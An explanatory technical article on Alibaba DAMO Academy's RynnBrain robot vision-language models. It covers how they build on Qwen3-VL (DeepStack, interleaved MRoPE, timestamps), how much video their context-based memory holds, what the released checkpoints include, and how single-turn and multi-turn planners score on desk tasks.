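# RynnBrain: how Alibaba's robot model is built on Qwen3-VL, remembers what it saw and locates things

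## What is RynnBrain, and what did Alibaba release?

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots from DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. DAMO published the first models in February 2026 and a successor, RynnBrain 1.1, in July. A RynnBrain model takes in what a robot's camera has recorded and a question or instruction in words. It returns text, which can include positions in the picture and the steps of a plan. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the models on their own robots.

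Suppose a robot has driven through a living room with its camera running and is then told to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of the sofa. By now the sofa may be behind the robot. *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the first models, gives an answer to this instruction as frame 7 of the video, point (347, 369). Both coordinates run from 0 to 1000, so the point is a little over a third of the way across and down the frame. The answer includes a frame number because the coordinates only identify a place within a particular frame.

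RynnBrain is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and produces text. Its input and output are made up of tokens, which are small units such as a piece of a word, a number or a patch of an image. DAMO started with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM from Alibaba's Qwen team, kept the architecture, and trained the model further on about 20 million samples, many of them about rooms, objects and robot tasks. The main question about RynnBrain is how much this further training adds, since nearly everything else in it comes from Qwen3-VL.

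Egocentric video comes from the camera of the person or robot that is acting. It is harder to follow than video shot from a tripod because the view moves around and objects leave the frame while they still matter to the task. Grounding means linking words to a position in an image or video, such as linking "the patterned pillow on the far left" to a point in frame 7. That point is an affordance point, the spot on an object where a person or robot would act on it, such as a door's handle.

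RynnBrain can take positions as input as well as output them. A user can mark an object with a frame number and a box, then ask about it. In examples from Dang and colleagues, the questions include what a marked object is made of (wood and fabric) and in which direction it lies (at 10 o'clock). Another is how far apart two objects marked in different frames are, and the model answers 1.02 metres.

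### The planner and the controller

DAMO calls RynnBrain a "brain" because it looks at the scene, works out what the instruction requires and chooses the next step. A second model, the controller, turns that step into movements of the robot's arm.

In one of DAMO's test tasks, a robot tidies a desk by putting thin pens in the holder, laying thick pens in a row by colour and clearing away the rubbish. The planner looks at the desk and writes a single step, such as picking up one particular pen, with the pen's coordinates. The controller uses this step, the current camera images and the state of the arm to produce a short run of movements. Then the planner looks again and writes the next step. The plan contains no joint angles or motor commands, so the same planner can work with different robots, but a controller has to be trained for the particular robot it moves. The weakness is that the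 controller carries out the planner's mistakes, so if the planner gives the coordinates of the wrong pen, even a perfect controller will pick up that pen.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a controller that turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. DAMO also made one, RynnBrain-VLA, by training the smallest RynnBrain model on demonstrations of six pick-and-place tasks, which people performed by steering a Franka robot arm.

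### What DAMO wanted to fix

Dang and colleagues argue that general VLMs have broad knowledge of the world but are poor at keeping track of space over time and at planning actions a robot can carry out, while models trained mainly on robot actions often lose that broad knowledge. Several groups had already tried to combine the strengths of both in an embodied "brain", meaning one made for a machine with a body. RoboBrain 2.0, for example, puts understanding, locating and planning into one VLM. Dang and colleagues find three limits in these earlier models.

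One is that their understanding of egocentric scenes is narrow, because their training covers only a few types of task or input. Such a model might find a cup but be unable to count the plates beside it or read the label on a jar. To address this, DAMO added training on counting, reading text in video, and detailed questions about single objects.

Earlier models also tend to reason about space from static images. This is enough for an arm bolted to a table, because one image can show its whole workspace, but a robot standing in the hall can't fetch something from the kitchen using only a picture of the hall.

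The remaining limit is that plans written only in text can be ambiguous and can easily mention objects that are not there. "Put the pen in the holder", for example, doesn't specify which of five pens to move. RynnBrain's plans include coordinates for the object, the place where it should go and the spot to grip. The model can still put a point on the wrong pen or on bare table, but a person or a program can check a point against the picture more easily than a phrase.

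Fixing these faults doesn't require a new kind of network. The narrowness comes from what the training data cover. Qwen3-VL already accepts video, so reasoning across frames needs suitable training examples more than a new architecture, and including coordinates in a plan is a choice of output format. DAMO's diagnosis therefore fits its approach of keeping the architecture and changing the data and format.

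### The February release

Alibaba DAMO Academy's model card *RynnBrain-8B* (the model's page on the download site Hugging Face) dates the weights and the code for running them to 2 February 2026. DAMO announced the model family on 10 February, and the technical report is dated 17 February. The Apache 2.0 licence lets companies and researchers use, change and redistribute the models if they keep the licence text and notices.

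Alibaba announced seven open models, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) and Zhang's *Alibaba (阿里巴巴) DAMO Academy Releases RynnBrain Embodied AI Model* (2026). Zhang also reports DAMO's claim that a robot could interrupt one task, do another and return to the first. The table lists the models, including a 4B model that is missing from the February report but appears on later model cards.

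| Model | Starts from | What it is for | On the model card's download list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | General use with little memory | Yes |
| RynnBrain-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | General use; a later addition | Yes |
| RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | General use; base for most variants | Yes |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | General use; largest of the first generation | Yes |
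| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Reasoning that mixes text with coordinates | Yes |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Following spoken-style directions through a building | Yes |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Planning the steps of a manipulation task | Yes |
| RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | The same, at the larger size | Yes |
| RynnBrain-VLA | RynnBrain-2B | Moving a robot arm | No |

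The base models answer all the kinds of question described above. DAMO then trained each variant further for one job. At each step, the Nav variant chooses whether to move forward 30 centimetres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, or stop. CoP stands for "chain-of-point", DAMO's name for reasoning with coordinates between the sentences.

Dang and colleagues describe three base sizes and four variants (CoP, Nav, Plan and VLA), seven models in total. The download list also has seven entries, leaving out the later 4B model, but two of them are different sizes of Plan and none is VLA. Liu, in Alibaba's English announcement, likewise names only three specialised models, as does Dang and colleagues' project page. As far as DAMO's own lists show, the technical report's statement that all checkpoints (saved sets of weights) are public therefore does not hold for RynnBrain-VLA. Outsiders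 can download the planner and test its plans, but they would have to train their own controller to repeat the robot-arm experiments.

DAMO promises public code, checkpoints and benchmarks for RynnBrain. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-9B*, the model card of the successor, refers readers to the RynnScale training system for details of pretraining. DAMO's promise makes no mention of the training data, which includes indoor videos that DAMO collected itself. Without those videos, another laboratory can adapt RynnBrain but cannot fully repeat the training that turned Qwen3-VL into RynnBrain.

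### What the sizes mean on a robot

The model names give the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in billions. The 2B, 4B and 8B models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. RynnBrain-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model in which many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, the "experts", and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. RynnBrain-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion per token.

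This design separates memory use from the work done for each token, which rise together in a dense model. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts and all of them have to be loaded. The work for each token depends on the number of active parameters. The published weights of the 2B and 8B models use two bytes per parameter, which lets us estimate both. To generate each token, the computer has to read the active parameters from memory once, and this often limits its speed. The last column below assumes that the robot's onboard computer reads 200 gigabytes a second and that every model uses two bytes per parameter.

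| Model | Parameters in all | Active per token | Memory for the weights | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | 2 billion | 2 billion | 4 GB | 50 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 18 GB | 11 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 60 GB | 33 |

(The model page for the 8B gives its size as 9 billion parameters, so the name rounds down.) At these rates, a 30-token answer, enough for a frame number and a point, takes at least 0.6 seconds on the 2B model, 2.7 on the 8B and 0.9 on the 30B-A3B. The MoE model is about three times as fast as the 8B but needs more than three times the memory. These are upper limits on speed, and they leave out the time to process the video, which for a long recording can exceed the time to write the answer. A team short of memory can also store the weights with fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the 30B-A3B shrinks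 to about 15 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy. The team can also run the model on a server and accept the network delay.

Longport's *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence* went further, claiming that the 3 billion active parameters allow robots "to move faster and more smoothly". This conflates the planner with the controller. A faster planner shortens the wait between steps, but how smoothly the arm moves within a step depends on the controller. DAMO chose the dense 2B model for the controller to keep the delay low.

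### Alibaba's other robot models

Zhang lists three earlier DAMO robotics projects: two open models, WorldVLA and RynnEC, and RynnRCP, a protocol for connecting robots. RynnEC is the most closely related to RynnBrain. DAMO reused RynnEC's method of scoring numerical answers about space in RynnBrain-Bench, its own test of how well models understand and locate things in household video.

In June 2026, Tongyi Lab, another Alibaba research unit, launched the Qwen Robot Suite, as Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*. The suite has three models: Qwen-RobotNav for navigation, Qwen-RobotWorld for predicting in video how a scene will develop, and Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA built on Qwen3.5-4B. Chen's title calls the suite Alibaba's first, although RynnBrain came out four months earlier. Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models*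 (2026) describes it more narrowly and accurately as the first complete robot family within the Qwen series. RynnBrain is also built on a Qwen model, but it is a separate product family under DAMO's name.

DAMO released the weights of RynnBrain 1.1 on 16 July 2026, and no later RynnBrain release had appeared by early December. It comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B. The largest is an MoE model with 10 billion active parameters. Its weights alone take up about 244 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it will usually need a server. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *RynnBrain 1.1* that they wanted the model's outputs to be more directly useful to a robot's hand. All three sizes learned to predict a contact point, meaning where and at what angle a gripper should close. The 2B and 9B models also learned to locate objects in three dimensions, in metres from the camera. A new RynnBrain-VLA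 ran on a humanoid, a two-armed robot and a system with dexterous hands, but the download list again includes only the base models.

RynnBrain 1.1 also starts from a newer model, Qwen3.5, instead of Qwen3-VL. Because the starting model and the training data both changed, a higher score for 1.1 than for the February models could come from either or both. Separating their effects requires comparing each RynnBrain model with the Qwen model it was built on.

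## What does RynnBrain take from Qwen3-VL?

RynnBrain has the same three parts as Qwen3-VL. A vision encoder turns pictures into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into tokens, and a language model processes the tokens and generates the answer. Most of the detail below therefore comes from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes the model before DAMO's training.

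### From a video frame to an answer

Suppose the frame with the patterned pillow is 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Qwen3-VL divides it into 1,200 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 40 across and 30 down. The vision encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch, called its features. Because the encoder combines information from across the picture, the features of a patch of plain fabric can reflect that it belongs to a pillow and not to a curtain.

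The projector then merges each block of two by two patches into one token. It is a small network of two layers, and it also gives each token the length that the language model expects. The frame now consists of 300 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Without the merging there would be 1,200, and a video would fill the model's context window four times as fast. (This counts the frame as a single picture. In video, Qwen3-VL handles neighbouring frames in small groups, which can lower the number per frame.)

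The language model receives these tokens in one sequence with the words of the instruction. In each of its layers, a mechanism called attention lets every token use information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The answer for the pillow is frame 7, point (347, 369). In a frame of this size, the point is about 222 pixels from the left and 177 from the top, in the seventh column and sixth row of the token grid. Each token spans 50 units of the coordinate scale horizontally and 67 vertically. To point more precisely, the model has to infer from the features where the target lies within a token.

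The encoder has about 400 million parameters in Qwen3-VL's 8B and 30B-A3B models and 300 million in the 2B and 4B models. Both versions started as SigLIP-2, an existing image encoder, which the Qwen team trained further on images of varying resolution. To test the effect of this training, Bai and colleagues attached the old and new encoders to the same 1.7B language model. The score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, rose from 58.7 to 66.1 with the new encoder. Since the encoder's design had changed little, this suggests that further training can considerably improve an existing network.

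### DeepStack

An encoder also has many layers. The early ones tend to preserve fine detail, such as edges and the strokes of letters, and the later ones represent larger things, such as whole objects. A conventional VLM passes only the final features to the language model, so some detail can get lost.

DeepStack gives the language model more visual information without adding tokens. The original version, in *DeepStack* (2024), took extra features from a high-resolution copy of the image and added them inside the early layers of the language model. Qwen3-VL instead takes them from three intermediate levels of the encoder. A separate projector converts each set of features, and each of the language model's first three layers adds one set to the values it already holds for the same image tokens, so our frame still takes up 300 places in the sequence.

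Bai and colleagues trained one model with DeepStack and one without, each on 200 billion tokens. DeepStack raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. Most of the gain came from tests that depend on small print and diagrams. DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) rose from 89.5 to 91.1 and InfoVQA (infographics) from 71.9 to 74.2, while RealWorldQA rose only from 67.7 to 68.1. DeepStack could help a robot read the label on a jar, but these results give little reason to expect a large effect on ordinary indoor scenes.

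Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested how a trained model uses the extra features, which a benchmark gain doesn't show. They gave the model two versions of one photograph at once, one of them with an object recoloured, such as a red bus turned blue. They sent one version through the main route, where the ordinary image tokens enter, and the other through the DeepStack route, then asked what colour the object was.

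Qwen3-VL's answers followed the main route. In the 8B model, recolouring the object in that route changed 81 of 124 answers, while recolouring it in the DeepStack features changed none. The pattern was the same in all three models that DAMO started from. After subtracting changes in answers about an object that was not recoloured, the main route changed 41% of answers in the 2B, 65% in the 8B and 52% in the 30B-A3B, and the DeepStack route changed at most 2%.

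The extra features can still help when the main image is poor. Du and colleagues blurred pictures of stripes until the 8B and 32B models each lost 50 percentage points of accuracy in naming the stripes' direction. Restoring clean DeepStack features recovered 48 of those points in the 32B but only 8 in the 8B. On questions about the attributes of objects in photographs, setting the 8B's DeepStack features to zero lowered its score only from 72.5% to 72.2%. DAMO built its main general model on the 8B rather than the 32B, so it started with the model whose DeepStack features compensate less for a poor image.

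This does not conflict with the gain that Bai and colleagues measured, because they compared models trained with and without DeepStack, whereas Du and colleagues changed the inputs of already trained models. Training with the extra features might also improve the main route.

Du and colleagues tested two Cosmos3 models, which started as Qwen3-VL and were trained further, but not RynnBrain itself. Both models still followed the main route, so RynnBrain likely does too, at least for colour. Pointing could be different, because work by Cui and colleagues links the DeepStack features to how Qwen3-VL tracks which object is in which position. Du and colleagues cite this work and consider their colour results compatible with it.

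### Interleaved MRoPE

Attention does not by itself account for where a token sits in a frame or when it appears in a video. Many models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the numbers that attention compares into pairs and rotates each pair like a clock hand. The token's position determines how far each pair turns, and each pair turns at its own speed. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their rotations depends only on how far apart the tokens are.

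Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, give the speed of pair *i* as

θ*ᵢ* = base^(−2*i*/*d*)

where *d* is the number of values that get paired up and θ is the angle in radians per position. With *d* = 128 there are 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Their experiments used a base of 1,000,000. Pair 0 then turns one radian per position and pair 63 about a millionth of a radian. The fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones remain useful over long distances.

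A text token needs one position number, but a video token needs three, for time, height and width. Multimodal RoPE (MRoPE) divides the 64 pairs among the three. AWS's implementation notes, *M-RoPE (Multimodal Rotary Position Embedding)*, give Qwen3-VL's split as 24 pairs for time, 20 for height and 20 for width. Using three numbers also keeps each one small. In AWS's example, an image of 16 by 16 tokens advances the position count by 16, while ordinary RoPE would advance it by 256.

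The Qwen team introduced MRoPE with Qwen2-VL. That version assigned the pairs in blocks, with the fastest going to time, the next to height and the slowest to width. Qwen3-VL interleaves the pairs, repeating the order time, height, width, so that each dimension gets some fast and some slow pairs. The four slowest pairs, which are left over, all go to time.

The table shows the effect on two tokens with identical content that differ only in time. Each result is the average cosine of the angles between their hands, with every time pair weighted equally. A result of 1 means that the tokens still match fully, and a result near 0 means that their distance in time has removed the match. Both layouts use 24 pairs for time and differ only in which pairs those are.

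| Layout | Slowest time pair completes a turn after | Match at 10 positions apart | Match at 100 positions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (pairs 0 to 23) | about 900 positions | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Interleaved (every third pair, then the last four) | about 5 million positions | 0.77 | 0.63 |

At 100 positions apart, every hand in the block layout has turned by at least 40 degrees, and most have turned much further, so they point in all directions and cancel out. In the interleaved layout, 16 of the 24 hands have turned by less than 33 degrees. The block layout therefore biases the model towards recent frames, although the model can still use distant ones if it learns to rely more on its slower pairs. This bias is a disadvantage for a robot that needs to recall a cup it passed ten minutes earlier.

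VideoRoPE and HoPE also fix this by giving time only the slowest pairs, but that leaves height and width with faster pairs. When Huang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, HoPE scored 57.81 on video and 70.19 on grounding, while their own interleaved method scored 57.64 and 75.46. Interleaving is therefore the better choice for a model that has to remember a scene and also point at things in it.

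It is less clear how much interleaving adds by itself. In the same comparison, the block layout scored 57.03 on video and 70.97 on grounding, but the interleaved method also restarts the row and column numbers for each picture. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the assignment of pairs and the numbering of tokens as separate design choices, and the scores support that separation. In their main experiments, on an older Qwen language model, Huang and colleagues also tried interleaving without the restart. It scored 51.29 on video, slightly below the block layout's 51.51, and 74.40 on grounding, above the block layout's 73.69. In AWS's example, the row and column numbers continue from the preceding text, so Qwen3-VL seems to use interleaving without the restart. The training sequences in these experiments were at most 32,000 tokens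 long, and interleaving might help more with longer videos. Bai and colleagues credit interleaving with a significant improvement on long video but publish no separate test of it.

### Timestamps

Position numbers give the order of the frames but don't directly show how many seconds passed between them. Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, tried to encode both by tying each frame's time position to its actual time in the video. In long videos this produced very large position numbers with wide gaps, and the Qwen team had to train on many different frame rates for the model to learn the scheme.

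Before each group of frames, Qwen3-VL inserts the time as a short text string such as "<3.0 seconds>", which the language model reads like any other words. The training data also included times in hours, minutes and seconds. The strings take up some of the context window, but they let the model connect a question about a particular moment to a time stated in its input.

It is unclear whether RynnBrain keeps these timestamps. In their description of video input, Dang and colleagues write that DAMO samples frames evenly and marks their order with temporal position embeddings, but they don't mention timestamps written as text. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain-2B*, the model card of the smallest model, has the label "qwen3_vl", which suggests that the model keeps Qwen3-VL's architecture. The card also has the label "custom_code", so DAMO may have changed how the software prepares a video.

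A frame number is enough to find the pillow in a recording, but to answer how long ago the robot last saw its owner's keys, the model also needs the time between frames. If that interval is fixed, the robot's software can supply it. For example, at two frames per second, frames 14 apart in the sequence are seven seconds apart.

### What Qwen3-VL could already do

Qwen3-VL has a native context window of 262,144 tokens, usually written as 256K. The Qwen team trained the model first on sequences of 8,192 tokens, then 32,768, then the full length. The final stage used 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on long videos and documents. The later instruction training included videos of up to two hours.

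To test recall, Bai and colleagues inserted one distinctive frame at different places in a long video and asked a question that only this frame could answer. At one frame per second, the model answered every question correctly for videos up to 30 minutes long. It scored 99.5% at about two hours, after the team extended its position numbers to cover a million tokens. These results come from the largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, and DAMO started from much smaller ones. The test is also easier than most household tasks because the frame stands out and contains the whole answer, while a robot more often has to connect several unremarkable views of the same room.

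Qwen3-VL can also locate things. It gives the coordinates of boxes and points on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image, and RynnBrain inherited this scale for its answers. From a single image, it can estimate a three-dimensional box that gives an object's position, size and orientation. The Qwen team had also trained it on material similar to DAMO's, including first-person recordings, objects and actions located in video, labels such as "graspable" and "pressable", and questions about what to move first to reach a book behind a monitor.

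The table shows how the three starting models scored on some of these abilities. Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different measures, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Test | What the model has to do | 2B | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (average) | Draw a box around a described object | 85.6 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Point to a place described by its surroundings | 30.3 | 54.2 | 53.1 |
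| VSI-Bench | Answer questions about space from indoor video | 53.9 | 59.4 | 63.2 |
| Charades-STA | Find when an event happens in a video | 54.5 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| SUN RGB-D | Place 3D boxes around objects in a room | 33.8 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

Finding a described object in a single picture was nearly solved before DAMO began. There was much more room to improve at pointing to places defined by spatial relations, especially for the 2B model, and at understanding a room from video. If DAMO's data has the intended effect, the gains should be largest on tasks like these.

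### What DAMO started from, and the move to Qwen3.5

DAMO started from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL, which the Qwen team had already trained to follow instructions and answer without writing out a long chain of reasoning. RynnBrain therefore inherits Qwen3-VL's trained weights as well as its design. Dang and colleagues say they "also employ" DeepStack and interleaved MRoPE, but both were already part of Qwen3-VL. They describe no new architectural module for perception or memory, so what they call spatiotemporal memory must come from earlier frames in the context window and from weights that DAMO's training adjusted.

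DAMO's training was small compared with Qwen3-VL's pretraining, whose four stages total almost 2.2 trillion tokens. If DAMO's 20 million samples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 100 billion tokens, under 5% of that. A small amount of well-chosen data can still change a model's behaviour considerably, but most of RynnBrain's knowledge of the visible world must come from Qwen3-VL.

RynnBrain 1.1 follows the same approach but starts from the newer Qwen3.5. Li and colleagues describe an encoder, a projector and a language model taken from Qwen3.5, again with DeepStack and interleaved MRoPE. Image coordinates still run from 0 to 1000, and the model still writes its answers one token at a time. The training data also changed, because DAMO added its own reasoning examples to match the style of Qwen3.5's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

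The new abilities in 1.1 did not require separate output networks either. For 3D grounding, the 2B and 9B models receive an image, an instruction and the camera's intrinsics, which describe how its lens projects a scene onto the image. They output nine values, three each for an object's position, size and orientation. DAMO converts these values to whole numbers so that the language model can write them as ordinary tokens. Li and colleagues name Qwen3-VL as one of the models whose nine-value format they followed.

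## How does its spatiotemporal memory work, and how much can it hold?

RynnBrain's memory consists of the video frames that the robot's software sends with a question. DAMO uses "spatiotemporal memory" to mean the model's ability to identify what was where and when from these earlier frames. The model's weights don't change while the robot works, and it has no separate store that fills up as the robot moves. If the software leaves out a frame, the model can't recall anything that appeared only in that frame.

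### Recalling an earlier frame

Suppose the robot has filmed the living room for 20 seconds and now faces the door. Its software picks two frames per second and sends all 40 to the model in order, followed by the instruction to lift the pillow. At 640 by 480 pixels, the frames become about 12,000 tokens, and position encoding marks their order. In every layer, the language model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and keeps them until the answer is complete. To write the next part of the answer, it compares its current state with all the keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The model therefore uses the same operation to find the pillow in a frame from 16 seconds ago as in the latest frame.

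Dang and colleagues write the video as V = (*I*₁, …, *I*ₜ), where *t* is the number of frames and a single picture is a video with *t* = 1. The model predicts each token *yᵢ* of its answer from

P(*yᵢ* | *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁, V)

In this expression, information about the past can come only from the frames in V and the words already written. Li and colleagues use the same formulation for RynnBrain 1.1. The sample code on Alibaba DAMO Academy's model card for the 9B version also loads one processor and one model, with no separate memory component.

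Dang and colleagues describe no map, database or object tracker running while the robot works. DAMO did use such tools to prepare the training data. The program MASt3R-SLAM reconstructed rooms in 3D and worked out the camera's path, and another program, SAM2, followed objects from frame to frame. DAMO turned the results into questions and answers, for example about the distance between two objects. The trained model has to estimate from the frames alone what these programs calculated.

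This keeps the robot simple, because it needs only an ordinary camera. But the model has no shared map to keep its answers consistent, so it might put two chairs 1.02 metres apart in one answer and give a different distance when the user rephrases the question.

An answer such as frame 7, point (347, 369) also doesn't specify where in the house the robot should go. To drive back to the pillow, the robot needs the position its camera was in when it took frame 7. Its software can record this position for every frame, using wheel sensors or a separate mapping program.

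The model can give directions relative to the robot. DAMO's training prompts for spatial questions place "you" in the last frame of the video. In one example from Dang and colleagues, the question is how far to turn clockwise to face an object marked in frame 82, and the model answers about 10 degrees. That angle is useful if the object is across the room, but it doesn't give the robot a route around a wall.

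### Choosing the frame

When DAMO's prompts ask for a position in a video, they tell the model to choose the key frame first and then give the coordinates. Since the model writes from left to right, the coordinates depend on the frame it has just named. If we treat each number as one step, the probability of an answer with frame *n* and point (*x*, *y*) to question Q is

P(*n*, *x*, *y* | V, Q) = P(*n* | V, Q) × P(*x* | *n*, V, Q) × P(*y* | *n*, *x*, V, Q)

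The first factor is the recall step, in which the model selects a frame. If it selects one taken in the hall, which doesn't show the pillow, no *x* and *y* coordinates can put the point on the pillow.

The best frame depends on the task. For an object, DAMO's training data use the frame that shows it most clearly, and for an affordance point, the frame in which the action is most relevant. A proposed movement begins in the frame that contains its starting point. For objects, RynnBrain-Bench accepts any frame for which the annotators marked a valid position, not only the clearest one, but the model must still draw the box accurately within that frame. Choosing a frame without a valid position scores zero.

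The model still had difficulty choosing frames after the first rounds of training. When DAMO prepared the reinforcement learning data for RynnBrain-CoP, it added examples in which an earlier version of the model had picked the wrong key frame.

It is less clear how the model matches each number to its frame. It may infer the number from the position encoding, in effect counting frames, or copy it from a label if the software writes one before each frame. The sample code on the 1.1 model card doesn't settle this, because it uses a single image. The difference matters most in long videos, where telling frame 311 from frame 312 by position alone is harder than reading a label.

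In either case, a frame number refers only to a position in the list of frames the software sent. Numbering starts at 0, so at two frames per second, frame 7 comes from 3.5 seconds into the recording. If the software later samples the same recording every seven seconds, frame 7 comes from 49 seconds in. A robot that saves "frame 7" as the pillow's location therefore also has to save the list of frames.

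### How much video fits

In the evaluation settings that Dang and colleagues published, the software samples two frames per second, up to a maximum of 512 frames. If a video is too long for that rate, the software spreads the 512 frames evenly over the whole recording. All frames together may contain at most 24,576 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 25 million pixels.

At the full rate, 512 frames cover 256 seconds, or a little over four minutes. Each frame then gets 48 blocks. For widescreen video, that is about 296 by 166 pixels before the software rounds to whole blocks. The living-room frame shrinks from 640 by 480 to 256 by 192.

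The table covers recordings of different lengths from this camera. The last column gives the chance that an object appears in at least one frame if it comes into view at a random moment and stays for three seconds. For a recording of *L* seconds, the interval between frames is 0.5 seconds or *L*/512 seconds, whichever is larger. The chance of capturing an object in view for *d* seconds is *d* divided by that interval, up to 100%.

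| Recording | Frames kept | Seconds between frames | Size of each frame | Chance of catching a 3-second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 | 0.5 | 640 × 480 | 100% |
| 1 minute | 120 | 0.5 | 512 × 384 | 100% |
| 4 min 16 s | 512 | 0.5 | 256 × 192 | 100% |
| 25 minutes | 512 | 2.9 | 256 × 192 | 100% |
| 1 hour | 512 | 7.0 | 256 × 192 | 43% |
| 8 hours | 512 | 56 | 256 × 192 | 5% |

The model loses detail long before it loses whole events. Frames of 640 by 480 pixels use up the pixel budget after about 41 seconds and then begin to shrink. By four minutes, a cup that was 40 pixels wide has shrunk to 16 pixels, half the width of a token. The model could then fail to recognise the cup or to tell it from another beside it.

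After an hour of video, the sampled frames are more likely to miss a three-second view than to include it. Because sampling is evenly spaced, ten minutes of an empty corridor get as many frames as ten minutes in which someone puts away the shopping.

DAMO used these settings for its benchmarks, but users can change them. Qwen3-VL's context window holds 262,144 tokens, more than ten times as many as this video budget could produce. However, a larger memory takes longer to process and needs more space. Each of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers stores 2,048 key and value numbers per token. At two bytes per number, 24,576 tokens take up 3.6 GB, and a full window takes up almost 39 GB, more than twice as much as the model's weights.

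### Whether frames share tokens

The number of tokens also depends on whether the model encodes frames one at a time or in pairs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes frame groups, which contain two frames each in the released models. Each token covers the same block in two neighbouring frames, so the full budget of 24,576 blocks becomes 12,288 tokens.

Pairing works well when neighbouring frames are half a second apart and look much alike. In an hour-long recording they are seven seconds apart, so one may show the kitchen and the other the hall, and both views would share the same tokens. It would also be harder for the model to identify the right frame, since frames 6 and 7 would share a position in time.

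Dang and colleagues write that each frame is encoded into visual tokens, which sounds as if RynnBrain handles frames separately. The answers in their examples include both odd and even frame numbers, so the model has at least learned to name either frame in a pair. Neither detail settles whether the frames are handled separately. If they are, the memory uses twice as many tokens, but it is easier to refer to a specific frame.

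### The shorter limits in training

For RynnBrain-CoP and RynnBrain-Nav, Dang and colleagues give a limit of 2,048 frames at two per second, which would be about 17 minutes of video. They also limit each training sequence to 16,384 tokens, which in practice is much tighter. With 2,048 frames, each frame would get eight tokens, enough for a picture of 128 by 64 pixels, and there would be no room for the question or the answer.

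At 48 blocks per frame, as in the four-minute example, 16,384 tokens hold 341 separate frames, or just under three minutes of video. With paired frames, they hold almost six minutes. At the original 640 by 480 resolution, they hold only 54 separate frames, or 27 seconds. The 2,048-frame limit is therefore a poor guide to how much these two models learned to remember.

RynnBrain-Nav's memory also includes the robot's actions. The model's training sequences alternate between camera images and the actions the robot took. If the robot turns right, sees a wall and turns back, the sequence contains all of this, which can help it avoid trying the same way again.

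The robot's movements are small, so the pictures add up quickly. A full turn takes 24 actions of 15 degrees, and walking nine metres takes 30 steps of 30 centimetres. Together these produce 54 pictures, enough to fill the training limit at 640 by 480 pixels. DAMO doesn't state the picture size it used for navigation, and smaller pictures would allow a longer walk.

The models may work on sequences longer than those they trained on, since they inherit Qwen3-VL's larger context window. Dang and colleagues list learning rates and batch sizes for the base models but no maximum training sequence length. RynnBrain-Bench doesn't test long memory. Its 3,616 clips contain 577,998 frames, an average of 160 per clip, which would be 80 seconds at two frames per second and less at a higher rate.

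### Dialogue history as a second memory

A robot tidying a desk also needs to remember what it has already done. To do this, RynnBrain-Plan treats the task as a conversation and keeps every earlier view in the context, along with the step written for it. Dang and colleagues call this history an explicit memory buffer.

Written steps are compact. If a sentence with its coordinates takes 60 tokens, 20 steps take 1,200, as many as four 640-by-480 pictures. A written step also records that the planner has already dealt with the red pen and what action it planned for the pen, which a picture of the desk may not show.

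To test whether this history helps, DAMO trained two versions of the planner. The single-turn version learned from separate steps, while the multi-turn version learned from whole conversations. Both came in 8B and 30B-A3B sizes. DAMO collected 100 expert demonstrations for each of three tasks and left a fourth task, clearing a table, out of training. In testing, a person carried out the planned steps with a handheld gripper, so that a robot arm's mistakes would not affect the results. The scores are the percentage of subtasks completed by the end, as judged by trained annotators.

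| Task and difficulty | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn | 30B, single-turn | 30B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Classification, easy | 72 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| Object Classification, medium | 20 | 100 | 30 | 91 |
| Object Classification, hard | 0 | 75 | 0 | 62 |
| Desk Organization, easy | 60 | 100 | 58 | 84 |
| Desk Organization, medium | 0 | 41 | 10 | 92 |
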